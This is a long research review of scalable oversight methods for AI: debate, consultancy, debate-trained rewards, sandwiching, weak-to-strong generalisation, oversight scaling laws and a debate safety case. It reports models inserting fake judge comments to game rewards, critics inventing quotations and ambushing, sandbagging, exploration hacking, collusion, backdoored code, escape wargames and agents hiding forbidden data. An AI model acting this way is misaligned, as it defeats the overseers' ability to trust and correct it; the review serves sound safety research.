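These figures compare people with their own earlier answers. Carro and colleagues reported no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. The final accuracies differ by nine points, but with so few people the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The readers of debates also started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing between two statements.

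Model judges had mixed results when they relied on their own knowledge:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Unlikely |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Unlikely |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | Yes |
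| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Unlikely |

Carro and colleagues did compare debate directly with consultancy for Claude Sonnet 4, and found no difference in final accuracy.

The models had probably seen many of these facts in training, so a debate was less likely to give them new information and more likely to mislead them. To create mistaken judges, the researchers told some models to hold a false belief about the topic and others to hold a true one. Debate then improved the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and of GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 63% to 44%, and the other models showed no clear change. This is weak evidence about how models revise their beliefs, because a model told to hold a belief may just be following the instruction.

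The small models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. After debates, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% when it came second. A developer using a model judge should therefore present each debate in both orders and check whether the verdict changes.

### One judge or several

Carro and colleagues also grouped their human judges into panels of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. Most of the benefit of voting is what arithmetic predicts. The panel members came from three experiments in which 59% of people were right after reading a debate. If three such people judge independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time:

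0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 ≈ 0.63

Discussing a debate after reading it did not help people judge it. In one experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose. People who discussed the debate with two models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

Confidence is more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. People who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. These confident verdicts made up only 28% of the total, so the rest would still need another form of review.

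Panels of models gained less. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 decided by majority vote, a difference that could be chance, and panels of seven were no better. Making three copies agree on an answer reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies that disagreed with the majority tended to switch to its answer, whether or not their own was right.

Panels drawn from several models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges different personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

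### Letting the advisers agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose replacing the contest with a joint search for the answer. Two models that disagree look for the specific point behind their disagreement. Over up to five turns, each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the exchange and decides.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions where two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

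| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |
| The stronger consultant alone | 64.6% |

Debate helped these judges no more than picking one of the two models' answers at random, which would have been right half the time. Collaboration did better, but the judges would have done better still by always accepting the stronger consultant's answer, if they had known which consultant was stronger.

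The judge also contributed very little, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. The result therefore depended on which model conceded. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 reached 67.6% by collaborating and 46.3% in debate, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 56.5% by collaborating and 52.2% in debate.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models cooperate honestly, and warn that two models can agree on a wrong answer. Collaboration is therefore a poor safeguard against models that might mislead the judge together.

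### Why the results conflict

Khan's model judges improved by 28 points, while most of Carro's did not. Khan's judges could not see the story and started near chance, so they learned something new from every genuine quotation. Carro's judges already had most of the facts at the start, and one debater in every debate had to argue persuasively for the false statement.

Elasky and colleagues found a clear lead over consultancy in three pairs, while Carro and colleagues found none with Claude Sonnet 4. In the Elasky experiments, critics could agree with a correct solution, and judges could test an objection by working through the code or grids. A judge without sources cannot test a claim about aviation policy this way and has to decide which account sounds more plausible.

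The results conflict most on the value of a second independent adviser. Jiang and colleagues found that it worked better than debate, but in Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks it was no substitute for a critic. Jiang's debaters had to keep their original answers, and the test used only questions on which the two models disagreed. The judges were also very weak and may have been unable to check either side. With stronger judges, debate overtook collaboration by about three points, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate depends on a judge who can test the arguments.

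## Using debate as the reward during training

When debate is used for training, the judge's verdict is the reward, so the debaters learn to argue in ways that win more often. A judge who slightly favors confident language will misjudge a few one-off debates, but over thousands of training debates, both debaters will learn to sound confident whether or not they are right.

In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that Google DeepMind keeps only the proposer's first answer after training and uses the critic and any later turns to make the reward accurate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie if this improves the proposer's answers. They therefore judge success mainly by how good those answers become.

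### The first gains from training

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages of the story the debaters quoted. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches and played out the debate from both. It learned to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

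Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also trained a consultant to persuade the judge unopposed. After this training, the judge sided with the consultant in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but was no more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant mostly repeated its earlier quotations.

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge both sides, and rebuttal added little. Judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% when they read two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% after debates. The researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

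### Google DeepMind's experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on hard competition mathematics. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

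Each training debate worked as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
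4. The proposer receives r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Averaging the votes makes the reward less erratic than using a single verdict.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, the judge scored the proposer's solution with no critic present. In the other, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, as in RLVR. This sets an approximate ceiling, because no judge can reward the final answer more accurately. Debate and the baseline used the correct answers only for measurement.

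| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.74% |
| Answer checker | 77.30% |

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the baseline and the ceiling that a method makes up:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

A ratio of two small differences is sensitive to small errors in either one. The ceiling comes from a single training run and could plausibly be as low as 75.85%, in which case the same debate result would give a ratio of 66%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate beat the baseline at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

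As training continued past the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with debate levelled off and stayed there. This difference matters more than the two-point gain, because a trainer without an answer key cannot see when the baseline's accuracy peaks and so cannot know when to stop.

The baseline model had learned to insert fake comments from the judge. It did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained with a critic did not learn to fake comments, though they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

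Tricks like this can spread easily to new questions. The model earned much more reward on its training problems than on held-out ones when the answer checker supplied the reward, but the difference was much smaller when the judge supplied it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the model's behaviour on many others.

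Debate took longer to reach its peak because only half of each batch trained the proposer and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

To test how much the judge's ability mattered, the researchers stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to fool this weakened judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critique helped further. With this rebuttal, a proposer trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critique alone.

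The rebuttal did not help with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already holding up. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on debates without training, left open whether later turns help during training even when they do not improve one-off verdicts. This result partly answers that question.

The extra turn did not make the debate more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In its rebuttal, the proposer wrote in capital letters and accused the critic in return. The proposer's first answers still improved, and DeepMind would keep only those.

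In another test, the proposer was instructed to give a wrong answer. Early in training it sometimes revealed this instruction, writing at one point, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Because correct answers earned more reward, it gradually learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was close to that of an ordinary proposer. Debate still outperformed the baseline in this test.

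With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. Throughout training, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing it, yet the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as usual.

These tests are mild because an instruction at the top of a conversation is easier to override than a habit the model learned in earlier training. Kenton and colleagues left learned misbehaviour for later work.

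### What did not help

Kenton and colleagues tried several cheaper or simpler changes:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge saw two attempts at the same problem and rewarded the better one. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** The proposer had to write short, separate steps that would be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.
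- **Draws, or a critic that never learns.** In preliminary runs, these versions of debate did no better than the baseline.

They also investigated why the critic stopped improving. Using the correct answers, they rewarded one critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones and another for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The first learned well, but the second learned slowly. The critic could recognise many errors but had trouble convincing the judge that they were errors, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict.

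Part of the difficulty is that the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. Even if the critic shows that one step is wrong, the answer may still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In the theory of debate, the judge only has to check the one small claim in dispute.

### When the critic learns to fool the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. Their proposer's answers also improved during training, but their critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In four-turn debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

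| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard, with room for the policy to improve | Easier, and nearly mastered before training |
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with long private reasoning | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning cut to 768 tokens |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Turns in the main runs | Solution, critique | Solution, critique, and in some runs a rebuttal and a final word from the critic |
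| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words |
| Proposer's answers | Improved, then held steady | Improved |
| Judge's verdicts | Held up for much longer than in the baseline | Increasingly rejected correct solutions |

Answers can improve even as the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones. Training compares several attempts at the same problem, so correct attempts still get a higher reward on average, and the policy still moves towards correct answers. But if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected correct and wrong solutions equally often, the reward would no longer indicate which answers are right.

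Kenton and colleagues think that Wells and colleagues weakened their policy by shortening its reasoning because their problems were easier. Nobody has tested the differences in the table separately, so the cause remains uncertain, but the evidence most directly supports the length limit. In DeepMind's preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic having the last word cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also had it in the main experiment.

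A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake to a weaker judge. Even with a 150-word limit, DeepMind's critic began to use bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate.

### Whether the critic needs training at all

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by selecting the best of many samples, because training runs are expensive and hard to compare. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

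"Best of n" means drawing n solutions at random from the pool and keeping the one the judge likes most. If the pool has N solutions and the judge's favourite has rank N, the chance of selecting the solution with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 1, each has a 2% chance of being selected. With n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance, because 1 − (49/50)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. Raising n therefore simulates a proposer trained harder to please the judge. The same method can select the critiques that damage a solution most, which simulates a better-trained critic.

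On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy when there was no critic but raised it when there was one. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt with proofs. The gains did not come from giving the proposer more room to think, though on proofs extra thinking worked better than debate.

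According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the harshest critique helped very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A trainer could therefore show the judge several critiques separately and average its scores, instead of only trying to make the critic harsher.

This seems to contradict DeepMind's result that frozen critics did no better than no critic, but the two experiments put very different amounts of pressure on the judge. Choosing among 50 ready-made solutions cannot produce a trick the model would almost never have tried, or carry a trick from one question to the next. Long training can do both, and it gives the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment's main results also cover only 28 questions, and DeepMind's test of frozen critics was preliminary.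 For a long run, it is safer to assume that the critic has to keep learning.

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows that a critique can win without being sound. A marker starts on the middle of three dots in a row and moves at random to a neighbouring dot at each step. The problem asks for the average number of steps needed to visit both ends. The correct answer is 5, because the marker needs one step to reach one end and four more on average to reach the other. The proposer's formula gave 6. One critic also calculated 6 but still called the formula wrong, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic incorrectly calculated 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

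### A failed attempt to train prover-estimator debate

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate assume that the players choose nearly optimal strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether language models learn such strategies. The debates were about stories, and larger models checked the final claims. Both players started from the same model with one billion parameters, compared with eight billion for the debaters in Arnesen's experiment.

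Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The researchers scored the estimator by (y − p)², where p is its probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The scores fluctuated throughout training without steadily improving. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's answers stayed near 0.5.

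Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale". In their view, the game rewards the right strategies, but ordinary training methods cannot find them. The evidence does not rule out scale as a cause. The eight-billion-parameter run shows only that a moderate increase in size was not enough, and Guan and Hou list model size among their limitations, along with very short debates, unreliable checking of the final claims and no training signal for splitting claims sensibly.

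The one-billion run was also too short to show where the incentives lead. It lasted at most 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, so the prover had at most 20 updates and barely changed. To show a structural fault, an experiment would need two models that can already split claims coherently and that become less truthful as they clearly learn to earn more reward. Guan and Hou do not think their results refute the protocol, and they recommend training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable before letting the two players compete.

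### Choices for a trainer

Elasky and colleagues advise comparing the critic with the judge on the intended task before training. If the critic has no advantage over the judge, training will reward it for style.

**Limits on the critic.** Capping critiques at about 100 words is a reasonable start, since DeepMind's runs at 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy. Telling the critic to be fair does not replace a cap. One set of DeepMind's instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for defeating them and learned to attack them anyway. *RLAC* (2025) restricts the content of a critique instead of its length. The critic must name one checkable requirement that the answer probably violates, such as a correct date of birth in a biography, and a separate validator decides whether the answer violates it. This leaves little room for rhetoric, but it works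 only if a validator can check the requirement.

A critic that speaks last can fit its attack to the finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. This makes the judge cautious about accepting answers, which is useful when wrong answers are a bigger concern than slow progress. If the judge is weak or has begun to reject sound solutions, the proposer should get a rebuttal. Letting the critic speak again after the rebuttal risks the ambush that Wells and colleagues observed.

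**Judge accuracy on held-out questions.** DeepMind tracked the judge on questions kept out of training, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Suppose a proposer gives 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones:

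| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Plain accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 73% | 0.25 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 47% | 0.20 |

When the proposer succeeds, plain accuracy barely changes, but MCC falls by half. The two acceptance rates show which player is responsible, and so whether to strengthen or restrain the critic.

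Some warning signs can be spotted without knowing the correct answers. These include a critic that wins nearly every debate, critiques that run close to the word limit or use more and more capital letters, and a judge whose explanations keep getting shorter. A steady win rate doesn't rule out a problem, because the proposer and critic may be changing at the same rate. DeepMind checked for this by matching proposers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages.

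Debate gives an accurate reward only if each side does its best to beat the other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before models develop this tendency. When Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained models set up to underperform on certain topics, performance recovered more slowly with weaker judges and longer debates. Planted errors can test the critic's effort as well as its skill if some are errors it has correctly identified in other settings.

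## Testing an oversight method before relying on it

As in the debate experiments, developers have to test an oversight method on tasks with known answers, then argue that the result will carry over to tasks where nobody knows the answers. The earlier check of a critic against its judge tests one component this way, while the experiments in this section test whole methods, with non-experts or small models as the weak overseer.

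### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Researchers choose a task that the model has the knowledge to do better than non-experts, but does unreliably when simply asked.
2. Non-experts use an oversight method to get good work out of the model. They may question it or retrain it, but experts may not help them, even through written material.
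3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
4. Experts judge the result.
5. The researchers improve the method and try again.

The goal is a method that works the first time, without step 4. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a model trained on both medical research and a lot of nonsense. They could accept only the answers that the model repeats under many different prompts. Doctors would then count the bad answers the non-experts accepted, such as popular myths that the model repeats every time.

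Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial in 2022. The participants could only chat with the model, and answer keys replaced experts. One task used exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to answer, although reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
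|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between one person and the experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the reading questions. Participants learned to ask about each option separately and to reset the conversation in between, so that the model could not build on its earlier claims. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up.

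The four participants were much worse at knowing when to trust the result, which step 3 requires. When their combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, as it did for most of their answers, they were right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the reading questions.

The trial was also easier than real oversight, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. The researchers excluded two of the ten participants, both of whom had beaten the model without help. This kept the model "sandwiched", but made it harder to notice people the model didn't help.

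### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the non-experts with a small model:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show what it could have achieved.

The result is the recovered gap, calculated in the same way as for debate training. The small model is the baseline and the copy from step 3 is the ceiling. The experiment is quick, needs no human participants and works with any pair of models, so researchers can use it to compare oversight methods.

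Weak-to-strong training is also an alternative to amplification and debate, which try to strengthen the overseer. It leaves the overseer weak and relies on the student, a larger model, to generalise beyond the overseer's labels. The hope is that the student has already learned to recognise safe code, for example, and needs the labels only to identify which of its learned concepts to report. But if the overseer labels every long program unsafe, the student may learn to judge programs by their length.

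*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) presents a theory in which a student's gain in accuracy over its teacher is roughly equal to how much the two disagree, so a student that copies every label gains nothing. A trainer can measure this disagreement without an answer key, but if the theory's assumptions don't hold, the student may disagree because it is wrong.

In 2023, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks between that weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. An extra training term that encouraged confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. The approach worked poorly for reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, and no remedy worked in every setting.

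Burns and colleagues name two reasons why the real problem may be harder. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could easily learn to copy human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may have had no easy way to imitate a small model's mistakes. GPT-4 was also trained on human-written text showing human-level performance on such tasks, but no such text will exist for abilities that people lack.

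By April 2026, Claude agents had recovered 97% of the performance gap in one setting, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how two people first spent seven days on four known methods and recovered 23%. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that automating such research is already practical.

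The agents were trying to improve a score that can only be calculated with correct answers. Their success is therefore better evidence about searching for a method with an answer key than about supervising work without one. The method may also transfer poorly. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a third-party summary, the method gained only 0.5 points on a production version of Claude Sonnet, which could have been chance.

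Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, found that what the student copies matters a great deal. They started with a small model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. Instead of imitating its answers, the student received a reward for each piece of text based on how that training had changed the small model:

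reward = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training).

If training raised a step's probability from 10% to 20%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowered another step's probability from 60% to 30%, the reward is −0.69, even though the small model still takes that step more often than the first one.

On a mathematics competition, the student initially scored 56.7% and the trained teacher scored 51.3%. Imitating the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%, while learning from the change that training had made in the teacher raised it to 63.1%. This is an efficient way to pass on skills, but the teacher had learned from automatically checked answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the teacher's reward is unreliable.

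### How oversight changes as models improve

A test with one pair of models does not show what happens when the overseen model becomes much more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. If the overseer has rating G and the opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

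P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against general ability, measured by people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it was able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once better play was impossible. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more able than the first overseer.

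| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would succeed half the time in debate, so its large lead over the other methods is less impressive than it looks. The effect of model capability is more encouraging. More able models were better judges, but more able debaters won no more often, as expected when they argue against each other.

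In Backdoor Code, the opponents' ratings rose faster than the overseers'. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect.

The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly more able one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. In the simplest case, each extra point of general ability adds one point to the rating in both roles. The chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is then

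P(n) = (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))⁻ⁿ

where D is the total gap in ability and a is the overseer's rating advantage over an equally able opponent. Suppose D is 800 and a is 400:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Shorter steps in a chain of oversight are easier, but each added step is another chance to fail. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent, a single step is best.

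Engels and colleagues extrapolated to a 400-point gap by assuming that the lines continue without levelling off. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no gap in the experiments was that wide. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate comes from extending the lines.

The calculation also treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model that passes one step will be a loyal overseer at the next. No experiment ran a chain of steps to test these assumptions. The opponents were hostile only because they were instructed to be, and the debaters could not collude. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the numbers are better used as a template for new measurements than as a forecast.

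### A safety case for debate

A developer who wants to rely on debate needs an argument that connects such tests to a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that argument would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The table breaks their four main claims into premises and adds evidence that has become available since.

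| Premise | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1a. Near-perfect debaters can exist with realistic computing power | Partly proved for prover-estimator debate |
| 1b. Ordinary training finds them | Tested: small models failed to learn prover-estimator debate, though simpler debates improved a model's answers |
| 1c. The debaters do not hold back good moves | Early tests on models set up to underperform; no guarantee |
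| 2a. Obfuscated arguments do not win | Proved for stable arguments |
| 2b. Real research questions have stable arguments | Not tested |
| 2c. A debate that explored every branch would reach the truth | Theoretical arguments only |
| 2d. Human judges make few systematic errors | Tested only where answers are known, with mixed results |
| 3. Continued training stops the error rate from rising during use | Argued, not tested |
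| 4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster | Argued, not tested |

Premise 1c concerns *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a critic might never raise a certain good objection, and its reward would level off as if it had nothing left to learn. One proposed check is to keep training the critic while the other debater stays fixed. If the other debater's reward hardly falls, the critic was probably withholding little. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a dependable check a major gap.

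Premise 2c could fail in two ways. Debate could reject good judgement, because an experienced researcher may rightly sense that an experiment is a poor idea without being able to justify this step by step. A debater could also change the meaning of a word between parts of an argument, which cross-examination guards against but prover-estimator debate does not.

For premise 4, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs five bad ones to sabotage a paper. If errors are independent and occur 0.1% of the time, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. At an error rate of 0.5%, it is 56%. The calculation does not hold if the agent can spread its sabotage across runs, so the company resets the data centre. It also does not apply to uses where a single bad action would be catastrophic.

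Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. It says that safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system. This criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which starts with the design of training and continues into use. But the sketch examines only one hazard, research sabotage, in detail.

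### When AI systems produce the evidence

AI agents may soon produce much of the evidence in a safety case. Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that this could make the case convincing but wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Reviewers are used to human mistakes and may miss other kinds. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

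Combining individually sound results can also introduce errors. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the studies are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in 1,000. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, the chance that all ten miss the model is at least 10%. Agents and their reviewers may all share such an assumption.

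Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods do not handle these connections well. Prover-estimator debate does account for them, but nobody has yet trained it successfully.

In most sciences, later failures expose such mistakes, but in AI oversight that failure might be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest practising on problems that are hard only for non-specialists, as in sandwiching, and on research projects completed too recently for the agent to have learned the outcome.

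The argument applies less to problems that a benchmark can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced every fault on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ones on those seven, although the researchers had no chance to revise theirs.

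The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid their use of forbidden data. Rules against such cheating are fairly easy to enforce when a program does the scoring. Chen and colleagues list scalable oversight among the tasks that lack this kind of automatic scoring.

### Use in production

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reported in October that there was no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories publish little about how they train their products, so undocumented use is possible. Their published work describes experiments. Chen and colleagues used an automated researcher to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is close to a product, but they were testing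 automated research, not debate or amplification. Anthropic plans further work on production-grade models.

People are reviewing less of the work that AI does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. This is closer to the 2016 problem of scarce human attention than to the later problem of superhuman ability. A method that helps a judge with one difficult answer may do little to help reviewers keep up.

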